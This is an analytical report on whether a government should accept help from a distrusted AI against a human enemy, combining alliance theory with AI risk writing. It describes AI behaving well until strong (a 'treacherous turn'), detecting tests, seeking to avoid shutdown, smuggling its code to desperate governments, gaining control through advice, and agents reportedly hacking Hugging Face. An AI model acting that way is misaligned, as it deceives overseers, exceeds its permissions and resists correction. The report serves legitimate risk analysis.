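# Accepting Help from a Distrusted AI Against a Human Enemy

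## The question and the example used throughout

A government or faction facing a dangerous human enemy may have access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could help it win but may have aims of its own. Whether to accept the help is partly a question for the theory of alliances, where writers have worried about strong helpers since antiquity. It is also a question for AI safety research, which studies how AI systems come to act against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Nobody has yet recorded an AI offering such help on its own initiative, so most claims about this situation rest on analogy and models, with some indirect evidence from the behaviour of present systems.

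A fable illustrates this ancient worry. Aristotle reports in the *Rhetoric* (book II, chapter 20) that the poet Stesichorus told it to the people of Himera, a Greek city in Sicily. They had made Phalaris military dictator and were about to give him a bodyguard. In the fable, a horse had a field to himself until a stag came and spoiled the pasture. The horse asked a man to help him get revenge. The man agreed, provided that the horse took a bridle and let him mount with javelins in his hand. The horse accepted, but he never got his revenge and belonged to the man from then on. Stesichorus told the citizens that they had already taken the bridle by making Phalaris dictator, and that giving him a bodyguard would let him mount.

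The horse lost his freedom in two steps, and Stesichorus warned the city after it had taken the first, while it could still refuse the second. The fable is good advice about timing but a lopsided guide to whether to accept help at all, because the stag was only eating grass. A horse threatened by a wolf would have had a much harder decision. Aristotle sets beside it a fable of Aesop's in which a fox covered in fleas turns down a hedgehog's offer to pick them off, because these fleas have drunk their fill and hungrier ones would replace them. Unlike the horse, the fox compares the harm she has with the harm that would follow. Neither fable is evidence, and Aristotle himself thought fables easy to invent and real precedents more valuable to a political speaker.

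The horse's reasoning survives as the proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", which people often credit to an ancient Indian manual of statecraft, *Kautilya's Arthashastra*, though Kautilya defines friends and enemies by location, regardless of character or common purpose. He calls the king whose land borders the conqueror's "the enemy", and the king on the far side of that enemy "the friend". Once the conqueror has taken the land in between, the friend becomes a neighbour and therefore an enemy.

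Kautilya's view of strong friends is much warier than the proverb's. He expects the enemy's enemy to send help "to secure his own personal safety", and he thinks there is no greater evil for a king than an alliance with a king of considerable power. He makes one exception, for a king whose enemy is actually attacking him, and the hard cases all fall under it.

The proverb wrongly equates a shared interest now with a shared aim later. Two parties with a common enemy both gain if that enemy loses, which helps predict how they will behave while the enemy is still standing, but not what either will want afterward. A government and an AI could both prefer the rival's defeat to the rival's victory and still rank the possible worlds after the defeat in opposite orders. The government would rank first the world in which it governs, and the AI would rank first the one in which nobody can switch it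 off.

### A government, its rival and an AI

Suppose that a government is losing ground to a stronger rival, perhaps in a war or in an arms race that it expects to lose within a few years. The government operates an AI system capable enough to change the result. The system might fix security flaws in the government's computer networks before the rival found them, or design a weapon that the government's own engineers could not. To do either, it would need more access than it has now to passwords, computing power and laboratories, and possibly control of machines. But the officials responsible for the system do not trust it, because it has sometimes bypassed its restrictions in tests, and they cannot tell whether it misread its instructions or was pursuing a goal of its own.

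This report calls these three "the government", "the rival" and "the AI". The government could also be a faction in a civil war. The offer may be as little as a line in the AI's answer to a planning question, or a general's memo arguing that the AI would do the job if the security staff let it. *Enlisting* the AI means accepting its help against the rival in a way that gives the AI access, resources or authority it did not have, so having it summarise a newspaper does not count.

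The question is hard only if the government has a real suspicion of the AI that it has neither confirmed nor ruled out. If it knew the AI was safe, the government could judge it like any other equipment, by cost and reliability. If it knew the AI was working against it, giving the AI more access would mean arming a second enemy. When it doesn't know, an honest official might put the chance that the AI has hidden aims at 5 percent or at 40, and must weigh that against the evident threat from the human enemy. More observation may not show whether the AI has hidden aims, because an AI that wanted access would have good reason to behave well until it got it.

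### Misalignment, takeover and the usefulness of power

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways a machine can come to have aims that nobody gave it. First, the designers may specify the wrong objective, so that the system pursues what they wrote down rather than what they meant. This happens readily in reinforcement learning, a central training method in which a system earns rewards for results that stand in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Second, rewards shape what a system does, but why it does it remains largely unknown. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and the difference may appear only when the system is used somewhere new. The problem is worse because today's leading systems can frequently tell a test from real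 use, and sometimes adjust their behaviour accordingly.

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it need not be conscious either. Misalignment is relative to someone's intentions. An AI that escaped its developer and faithfully served a foreign ministry would be misaligned with the developer but aligned with the ministry. The government in the example has the worse worry that the system may pursue aims no one intended.

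*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the standard argument for why stray aims should lead to a struggle for power. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unaltered, becomes more capable and gathers resources, so systems with very different final goals should all pursue these intermediate ones. Gloor's deliberately silly example is a superintelligent spam filter that concludes that the surest way to reduce spam is to take control of the planet and remove everyone who might send any. A modest goal such as protecting the White House would not help, he argues, since more resources always make success a little more certain. A system that expected people to catch and punish a grab for power would pretend to cooperate at first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the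 eventual reversal a "treacherous turn".

The argument relies on the assumption that the AI is a maximiser, one that never treats a goal as sufficiently achieved. Gloor's model for this was the chess computer, which searches for the best move it can find, not just a decent one. Today's language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to earn rewards, match that description less closely. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini therefore present the argument as holding under certain assumptions in *Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Vinding (2018) went further in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, answering Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph.

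Experts have not settled how great a threat misaligned AI poses. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. The example assumes roughly the same uncertainty. Its AI is *suspected-misaligned*, meaning that the government gives a real but uncertain probability to the AI being misaligned.

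*AI takeover* means an outcome in which an AI holds lasting power that humans cannot take back. It could happen quietly. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a system that gains control through its advice without ever leaving its confinement. People come to act on its recommendations routinely because its record is good and they lack the time or confidence to check them. Officials also have a motive to go along, since nobody blames a person for following the machine. The quantity that matters for the government's decision is the *added takeover risk*, the probability of takeover if it accepts the help minus the probability if it refuses. The second probability may be above zero because the rival may also have AI systems.

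### Four grades of help

"Help" covers very different things, and they differ mainly in what the AI receives in exchange.

1. **Analysis.** The AI reads reports, images and intercepted messages and tells people what it finds. People take every action. The AI gains knowledge, and some influence over what commanders believe.
2. **Cyber defence.** The AI guards and repairs the government's networks. It needs standing credentials and permission to change things without asking each time, and whatever can repair a network can also hide in it.
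3. **Weapons design.** The AI works out devices that people then build. Engineers can test whether a device does what they ordered. They may have no means of finding out what else it does.
4. **Running forces.** The AI directs drones, missiles or whole formations, because people are too slow to do it.

The order of the grades is rough, since a government might sensibly fear an AI with free access to its networks more than one that only draws blueprints. The grades also overlap. Sotala mentions robots that locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. Such a robot only gives information, which is the first grade, but soldiers who have learned to trust it are in effect carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove a formality. Sotala also cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on missile defence systems that left the human operator a few seconds to accept or override the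 computer's plan, which may be too short for a meaningful decision.

The losing side is likely to feel the most pressure to climb the grades. Rendall and colleagues make this point about the most extreme case, the launch of nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't hand that decision to AI, but automating it might still appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

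Governments have so far reached the first grade in earnest. The best-documented case is American. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, an October 2026 report by the Polish broadcaster, relays it from anonymous sources who spoke to the BBC. The US Defense Department used Maven, its main platform for sorting intelligence, to feed satellite images and drone footage to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. The models helped identify potential military targets and draft one-page reports for superiors, and Claude also supported operations against Iran. The department was then in an open dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to lift safeguards concerning mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products.

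The department missed the deadline. It was still moving its classified work elsewhere in mid-September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems can be hard to remove once an organisation has built them in. Meanwhile, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, found civilian agencies clamouring for Anthropic's Mythos model after the White House had tried to ban the company's products. The episode is good evidence that a government will keep using an AI while it fights with the supplier, and that withdrawal is slow. But Hegseth objected to the company's terms, not to any aims of the model, so it isn't evidence of how officials would treat a model they suspected of pursuing its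 own aims.

A closer match involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 26 August 2026 the company published a technical report on an incident in which its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite that report among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Five days later the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified military work. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the approval followed months of security testing. The product joined the department's AI portal together with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The model behind the hack and the one in the product may not have been the same, and unclassified office work is very different from the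 running example. Still, the US government widened its use of OpenAI's technology within a week of the company reporting serious unauthorised behaviour by its agents.

### The idea in earlier writing on AI risk

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) observed that most discussion of AI risk has followed one scenario, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. In the example used throughout this report, the AI doesn't have to escape because the government lets it out.

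Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk contains a short version of this. Among the "backup plans" of an AI that fears disconnection, it lists smuggling the AI's code and building plans abroad, preferably to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". The AI would promise them world domination if they built a second copy and gave it access to all their strategic resources. This is only one sentence in a list of speculative strategies, and the AI approaches strangers, whereas the AI in the running example already belongs to the government. But Gloor noticed, as the horse did not, that the helper chooses whom to approach. It does best with someone desperate, so a government that receives such an offer should ask why it was chosen.

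A few months earlier, Sotala had looked at the same transaction from the human side in a post for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk). He gave four reasons why people might deliberately release an AI: profit or competitive pressure, moral objections to confining it, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. He credits the last to Miller, who argued in 2012 that someone close to death, for instance from "being on the losing side of a war", might release even a potentially dangerous AI. Sotala adds that this would be rational for people who mainly valued their own survival and thought a small chance of rescue better than near-certain death.

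A government will seldom meet those conditions. Defeat in war kills some people and leaves most alive under a regime they hate, so the leader usually faces "near-certain death" but the country does not. A government that accepts the AI's help also risks other people's lives, including those of people in neutral countries, who could lose everything in a takeover and would gain nothing from the victory. Miller's argument is a very good explanation of why a cornered ruler would accept, but a much weaker case that he should.

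### The order of an adviser's questions

To do better than the cornered ruler, an adviser would begin as the fox did, by comparing the rival's threat with the AI's. One starting point is Stephen Walt's theory that states ally against the most threatening power, which need not be the strongest. The comparison depends on intentions, so the adviser next judges what the rival and the AI each want, using very different evidence for each. Much of the evidence about the rival may have come through the AI, so the adviser has to check it before relying on it. The adviser then considers which defeat the country could recover from, and can finally try to calculate whether the help is worth its risk.

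The adviser's first estimate will probably be too favourable to the AI, because it treats the help as a one-time exchange with a fixed downside. The adviser therefore has to add the power that the AI gains by being useful, and ask what happens to the partnership once the rival is beaten. The adviser can check both against the history of sides that won with outside help, including the borrowed troops that Machiavelli warned princes against. If the corrected estimate still favours acceptance, the adviser considers what terms to set and whether any alliance can restrain such a partner. Meanwhile, the rival will be making its own estimate and may turn to an AI that it distrusts just as much. The moral question comes last, because whether an emergency can excuse such a gamble depends on how near and how terrible the danger is, and on what else the government could still try.

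## Comparing the rival's threat with the AI's

An adviser comparing two threats needs an account of what makes one party more threatening than another. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, offered one in the 1980s to correct balance-of-power theory. Kenneth Waltz, that theory's leading modern author, had argued that lesser states with a free choice join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Others expected *bandwagoning*, in which states join the stronger side to be spared or to share its winnings. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) objected that both camps predict badly because they consider only capabilities. In his *balance-of-threat theory*, states ally against the most threatening power, and how threatening a power is depends on four things.

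*Aggregate power* is a state's total resources, such as people, industry, soldiers and technology. *Proximity* matters because a neighbour can usually do more harm than a distant state. *Offensive capability* is the part of a state's power that it can use to attack others. *Perceived intentions* are what others think the state means to do. Walt gave these four factors no weights, so they can't be added up into a single score.

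The world wars show why Walt thought power alone was a poor guide. Early in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria. After Russia dropped out and the United States came in, the coalition's share was 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. States that balanced against power alone would have joined Germany. Walt argues that the Allies all recognised Germany as more dangerous because of what it was doing, even though it was weaker.

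That explanation relies mostly on perceived intentions, and a historian who already knows which side a state joined can easily conclude that the state felt threatened by the other. Walt conceded that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but thought the balance of power was no easier to measure.

### Walt's tests

The first big test was Walt's *The origins of alliances* (1987), which set out five general hypotheses about why alliances form and checked them against diplomatic history, especially the alliances of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt found that states sometimes sided with a threatening power, which is called bandwagoning, but were more likely to join forces against it. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states next to a strong one, especially if no ally was available, the war already looked decided, or the threatening power seemed open to appeasement.

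Walt's 1988 article applied the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and again concluded that threat explained their alliances better than power did. Iran in 1946 is the most useful of his cases here because it met several of the conditions for bandwagoning. Soviet troops had stayed in the north after the war, separatists were running their own governments in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region, and the United States would promise very little.

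Prime Minister Qavam agreed to an oil deal with Moscow but tied it to a complete Soviet withdrawal, arguing that parliament had to ratify the deal and that Iran could not elect a parliament with Russian troops on its soil. (Parliament later rejected the deal.) In August he invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, to join the cabinet. By September he had decided that conciliation wasn't working. He and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador what specific help they could expect, and got cautious answers. The Shah still ordered the Tudeh out of the cabinet on 17 October, eleven days before Washington announced a sale of military equipment.

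Several historians give the ambassador's private urging much of the credit, so Iran had some encouragement. Still, though it was weak and had a foreign army inside its borders, it neither submitted to its threatening neighbour nor waited for a protector's guarantee. A government that thinks it must choose between surrendering and accepting the AI's help should carefully consider Qavam's middle course of making concessions he could take back.

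Walt's evidence shows what governments did, not whether they were right to do it. An adviser who uses the theory to recommend a choice is also assuming that ranking threats this way tends to turn out well.

### How often enemies of enemies fight each other

*What is the enemy of my enemy?* (Maoz et al., 2007) used social network analysis to compare the direct relations between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001 with the allies and enemies each pair had in common. Pairs that shared the same enemies and allies were disproportionately likely to be both allies and enemies of each other at the same time, whereas two states with the same enemy shouldn't be fighting each other if states ally against common threats. The likelihood of conflict rose with the number of these contradictory ties.

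Geography may explain part of this. Neighbours tend to have the same enemies and also have more to quarrel about, and Maoz and colleagues find that a shared border makes the contradictory pattern more likely, as do strategic rivalry, opportunism and equal strength. Joint democracy, economic interdependence and membership of the same international organisations make it less likely. A government and its AI have no border treaty, no trade in the ordinary sense and no international organisation in common, so they lack most of what usually keeps allies from fighting each other.

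Fights between allies are not rare. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) cites a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allied states over the same period, 1816 to 2001. The figure is a count rather than a rate, and studies of this kind usually count threats and shows of force as conflicts, so it is weaker evidence than the network study.

Niou and Zeigler also modelled the choice of a distrusted partner. Three players have resources that add up to 1, and each divides its share between arms and production. A player's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and the winner takes everything not spent on arms. If all three fight alone, each spends 2/9 on arms and has an expected payoff of 1/9 (0.11). If two ally, they protect their own resources and split the loser's in proportion to what each contributed. For three players with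 equal resources, Niou and Zeigler's formulas give each ally 10/81 (0.12) and the outsider 25/81 (0.31). The allies gain little over fighting alone because each relies on the other to arm.

Distrust changes that, because an ally who expects trouble from its partner arms more and shirks less, which makes the alliance more likely to win. Suspicion of a helper is therefore not by itself a reason to refuse, and in the model a risky partner can even be better than a safe one. But Niou and Zeigler also find that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends (join the stronger side) and balance with enemies (join the weaker side against the stronger). Mao Tse-tung attributed his success in the Chinese civil war to a similar rule, allying with the lesser enemy against the most immediate threat. Under this rule, whether the government in the running example should accept the AI's help depends on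 whether the AI is the lesser enemy.

### Scoring the rival and the AI

The rival has far more aggregate power today. It owns its soldiers, factories and ships, and analysts can count them. The AI owns nothing, not even the computers it runs on. Rendall and colleagues point out that its power is also hard to measure, because software can't be counted like planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. It could also grow in a way no country can, because a state needs about twenty years to raise a new soldier, while a trained AI system needs only more computing power to run another copy of itself. Niou and Zeigler's model can't represent such a partner because its players have fixed resources.

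The AI is the greater threat in terms of proximity. The rival is across a border or an ocean, but the AI is already inside the networks that the government uses to see, communicate and pay its soldiers. Walt used the term "penetration" for one state manipulating another's politics through sympathisers, lobbies or officials, and he didn't find it to be a strong cause of alliances on its own. But his finding concerned foreign embassies and their friends, and an AI that drafts the minister's briefings is much better placed than any embassy. The government can also reach the AI's machines far more easily than it can reach the rival's capital. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, because it would spread copies of itself or talk someone out of it. Pulling the plug may still work on a weaker system.

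Walt's theory fits worst on offensive capability. The rival's missiles exist whatever the government decides. The AI can already do some damage on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face, but it can't occupy a city. The government would supply most of its ability to attack by enlisting it and giving it credentials, laboratories and drones. Walt's states choose allies in response to existing threats, but here the choice of ally creates much of the threat. The AI's offensive capability therefore needs two scores, one if the government enlists it and one if it doesn't.

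The rival's intentions are usually bad but fairly well known, and they have limits, since most conquerors want land, obedience or a different regime. The AI's intentions may be harmless or may be incompatible with human survival. Judging the AI's intentions takes very different evidence from judging the rival's. Walt notes that the world was slow to respond to Nazi Germany until events had made Hitler's aims plain. An AI that behaved well until it was strong would not provide that sort of warning.

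The AI also has no territory, which makes it harder to deter. States deter each other by threatening things that the other side can't move out of reach, such as cities and armies. An AI with copies in several countries has nothing comparable to lose. Its closest equivalent is the data centre, which the government or a company owns and which people need for other purposes, so bombing it would hurt them too. On the other hand, the AI has no old grievance about a province, and it might never want what the rival is fighting for.

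Most governments facing an armed and hostile neighbour would see the neighbour as a greater threat today than the AI, and they would probably be right. That ranking is much less certain once they also consider what they would be giving the AI by accepting its help.

### Two objections to Walt

In "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994), Randall Schweller criticized Walt for treating joining the stronger side only as a way of giving in to a threat. States often do it because they want something. Nobody forced Mussolini to attack France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten it. If Schweller is right, a government can present its ambition as a response to a threat. An adviser could ask whether the government would still want the AI's help if the rival offered a secure peace tomorrow. If it would, the government isn't basing its decision on the comparison of threats. Schweller's point also applies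 to the AI, because a helper that joined for gain could switch sides for a better offer.

The historian Paul Schroeder made the more basic complaint that threatened states mostly didn't balance. "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (1994) surveys European politics from 1648 to 1945 and finds that many hid, by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet. Others bandwagoned, or tried to remove the source of the quarrel through a wider agreement, which Schroeder called transcending. He thought states often balanced only after other policies had failed. But Legro and Moravcsik, who declared the whole realist school to be in trouble, said thin evidence for recurrent balancing wasn't the problem.

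For the government in the example, Schroeder's list is more useful than his verdict on the theory. Asking only whether the rival or the AI is worse leaves out options that don't involve siding with one against the other. The government might stall the rival, find a human ally, or agree with the rival that neither will hand its forces to a machine. These options may all be bad, but they belong in the comparison. It is also dangerous to apply the proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" mechanically. The review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) describes Alvin Saperstein's argument that doing so provokes wars, because it builds coalitions against a common target and can lock three parties into conflict.

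### How Washington ranks the two threats

The US government mostly talks as though the rival's threat comes first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the country was "leading China, and all others". They also list his administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to ranking the two threats. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he said that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. "Alignment" is ambiguous here, because Hegseth had just been complaining about slow committees and may not have been thinking of machines with aims of their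 own. The same month, a Pentagon memo announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force.

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on how this works in practice. It surveyed ten officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that pick out targets and process surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify that office's duties and fix its staffing,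 but had not acted on them by 22 October.

The sample was only ten projects, some at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey asked about oversight and reliability, so it can't show whether a Pentagon system has hidden aims. It does suggest that the department puts enormous effort into measuring the rival's threat and very little into measuring the AI's, which would make any ranking of the two threats mostly a guess.

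The US government's actions don't fully match its words, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought the winner of the AI race would win everything would be very unlikely to let its rival buy those chips.

### The case for ranking loss of control alongside defeat

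Rendall and colleagues want officials to consider three dangers together: a rival overtaking them, a war, and people losing control of AI. They call an analysis without the third "drastically incomplete". A state that gained a decisive lead through superintelligence could end the rough equality among sovereign states and dominate the others. But if the superintelligence escaped control, it would dominate instead, and the state that built it would be as powerless as its defeated rival. Their paper is about racing to build such a system rather than accepting help from one that already exists. The argument applies to accepting help to the extent that doing so would also put the AI in a position to take control.

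The best reply is that beating the rival also helps with the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. In the running example, the government would win first, with the AI's help, and then take its time examining the AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking while it still could, and on the winner caring about safety after it had won, which they see little sign of. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The doubt about whether the winner would care about safety seems the strongest objection here, because a government that couldn't find time for safety under threat may not look for it after winning.

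Another, blunter position acknowledges the danger and accepts it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this position to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who held it might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Comparing the two at the same date

People who sell weapons or want protection have reasons to exaggerate a rival's threat. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from actors associated with the United States, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They also doubt that China is racing. Walt gives an example from a country seeking protection, quoting a French official of the early Cold War who wanted to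 keep up the "indispensable Communist scare" because it brought in American help. An estimate of the rival's threat should therefore come from someone who gains nothing if the government enlists the AI.

Familiarity biases the comparison in the same direction, because generals know more about the rival's army than about the AI. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence that by hypothesis nobody can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

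The worst mistake is to compare the rival's future power with the AI's present power. It is an easy mistake to make because war planners' job is to think about future threats. The general's briefing describes the rival five years from now, with more ships and its own advanced AI, but it describes the distrusted AI as it is today, when it needs a password from the security staff.

If the rival's strength grew by 10 percent a year and the AI's abilities doubled every year, then after five years the rival would be 1.6 times as strong and the AI 32 times as capable. These figures are invented, and no real scale measures both armies and software. But in this example, a briefing that projected the rival's growth and assumed the AI would stay the same would understate the AI's abilities after five years by a factor of 32.

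The opposite mistake is to compare the rival's current army with a vastly more powerful AI of the distant future. A country that loses its independence next spring will have no say in how AI develops over the next decade. The adviser has to pick a date and estimate both threats for it twice, once assuming the government accepts the AI's help and once assuming it refuses. The AI will probably improve even if the government refuses, so only the power it gains by being enlisted counts towards the added takeover risk.

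The Gulf monarchies did something like this in 1980. According to Niou and Zeigler, revolutionary Iran was their immediate danger, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which claimed Gulf Arab territory, was their long-term one. They financed Saddam's war against Iran and let him attack from their territory. But they also formed an alliance among themselves and moved closer to the United States, and they were glad they had when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. They could risk helping Saddam because the United States was much stronger than he was and was willing to help them against him. A government that enlists an AI would have to ask who could help it against the AI.

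## Judging the intentions of a rival state and of an AI system

Although Iraq had an old claim to Kuwait, Kuwait and the other Gulf monarchies largely took Saddam Hussein's threats in 1990 for a bluff until he invaded. A government has to infer what a rival wants, often while the rival is trying to mislead it. A state planning an attack wants to look peaceful until it is ready, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter attackers. A speech about friendship is therefore weak evidence, because a hostile state can give one as easily as a friendly state can. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk", and much of their work on intentions is about finding better evidence.

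### Signals that cost something

The usual answer is to look for an action that a hostile state would lose too much by faking. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can *tie their hands*, for example with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can *sink costs* by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In his game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon said he was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't apply in every real case.

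A state can use such signals to convince an opponent that it will fight. An adviser assessing a rival or an AI is more interested in signals that it won't attack, which political scientists call reassurance. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance can succeed only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A risky act of cooperation can then show which kind of player someone is.

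*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) assigns numerical payoffs to Kydd's game. Two players each choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. Either type loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, and both get nothing if both defect. *Trust* is the probability a player assigns to the other being benign. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if its trust is at least 50 percent, even assuming that all benign players cooperate.

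With trust at 20 percent, two benign players could not cooperate unless they first played a round for smaller stakes. With these payoffs, if the first round is worth less than 40 percent of the second, a hostile player has reason to cooperate at first and cheat when more is at stake. If it's worth more than about 67 percent, a benign player won't risk cooperating. Between those limits, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each player learns from one move what the other is. For any level of trust *t* below one half, the range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). It narrows as trust falls (at 10 percent trust it is only 20 to 25 percent) but never disappears, which is why Kydd thought that benign states could always find a way to reassure each other.

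Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust was a much bigger obstacle than Kydd's theory predicts. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain about each other. Laboratory subjects differ from foreign ministers, but they had simple rules and knew the payoffs exactly, advantages that ministers lack.

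Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder for real states than earlier models suggested. A rising state may cooperate only because others can still punish it, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. Many reassuring gestures, such as disarming, would also leave an honest state more vulnerable. Honest states therefore hesitate to make them, so a hostile state that also avoids them can more easily pass for an honest one. Finally, the observer may not know which issue a state is really cooperating over, and that issue may matter little to the observer.

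### What leaders and intelligence services look at

All of this assumes that somebody notices the signal. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what governments pay attention to. She studied British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In all three cases, political leaders relied on different evidence than intelligence services did.

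Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, said intelligence was always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942. By that November, their attaché in Berlin had moved the likely date to autumn 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those forces.

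Leaders relied much more on their own impressions of people. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan was influenced by some major Soviet concessions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan that began in 1988, but he also attributed his change of mind to how much he had come to like Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits. Officials also drew different conclusions from the same acts. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of Soviet aims, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. None of Gorbachev's concessions persuaded Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that Moscow had stopped trying to expand.

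Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish who was right, but the same method led Chamberlain to trust Hitler and Reagan to trust Gorbachev, which is a good reason not to rely on it. More evidence won't necessarily make officials agree. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people react to costly signals, found that those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals increased disagreement.

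Both habits would be dangerous with an AI. Reagan formed his impression of Gorbachev over four summits, but an official can talk to an AI system all day and come away thinking it helpful, modest and likeable. Companies train their systems to make that impression, so it is very weak evidence of a system's aims. Security staff, like the Chiefs of Staff, might treat high scores on tests of ability as evidence of bad intentions, although ability determines only how much harm an AI could do and doesn't show whether it wants to do any.

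### Whether anyone can know

Sebastian Rosato thinks trying to read a state's intentions is hopeless. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. He gave his reasons in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a state's plans, and they can lie about them. Even with the archives open, historians still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Knowing that a state wants only security wouldn't be enough either, because it may decide to eliminate its rivals to become safe.

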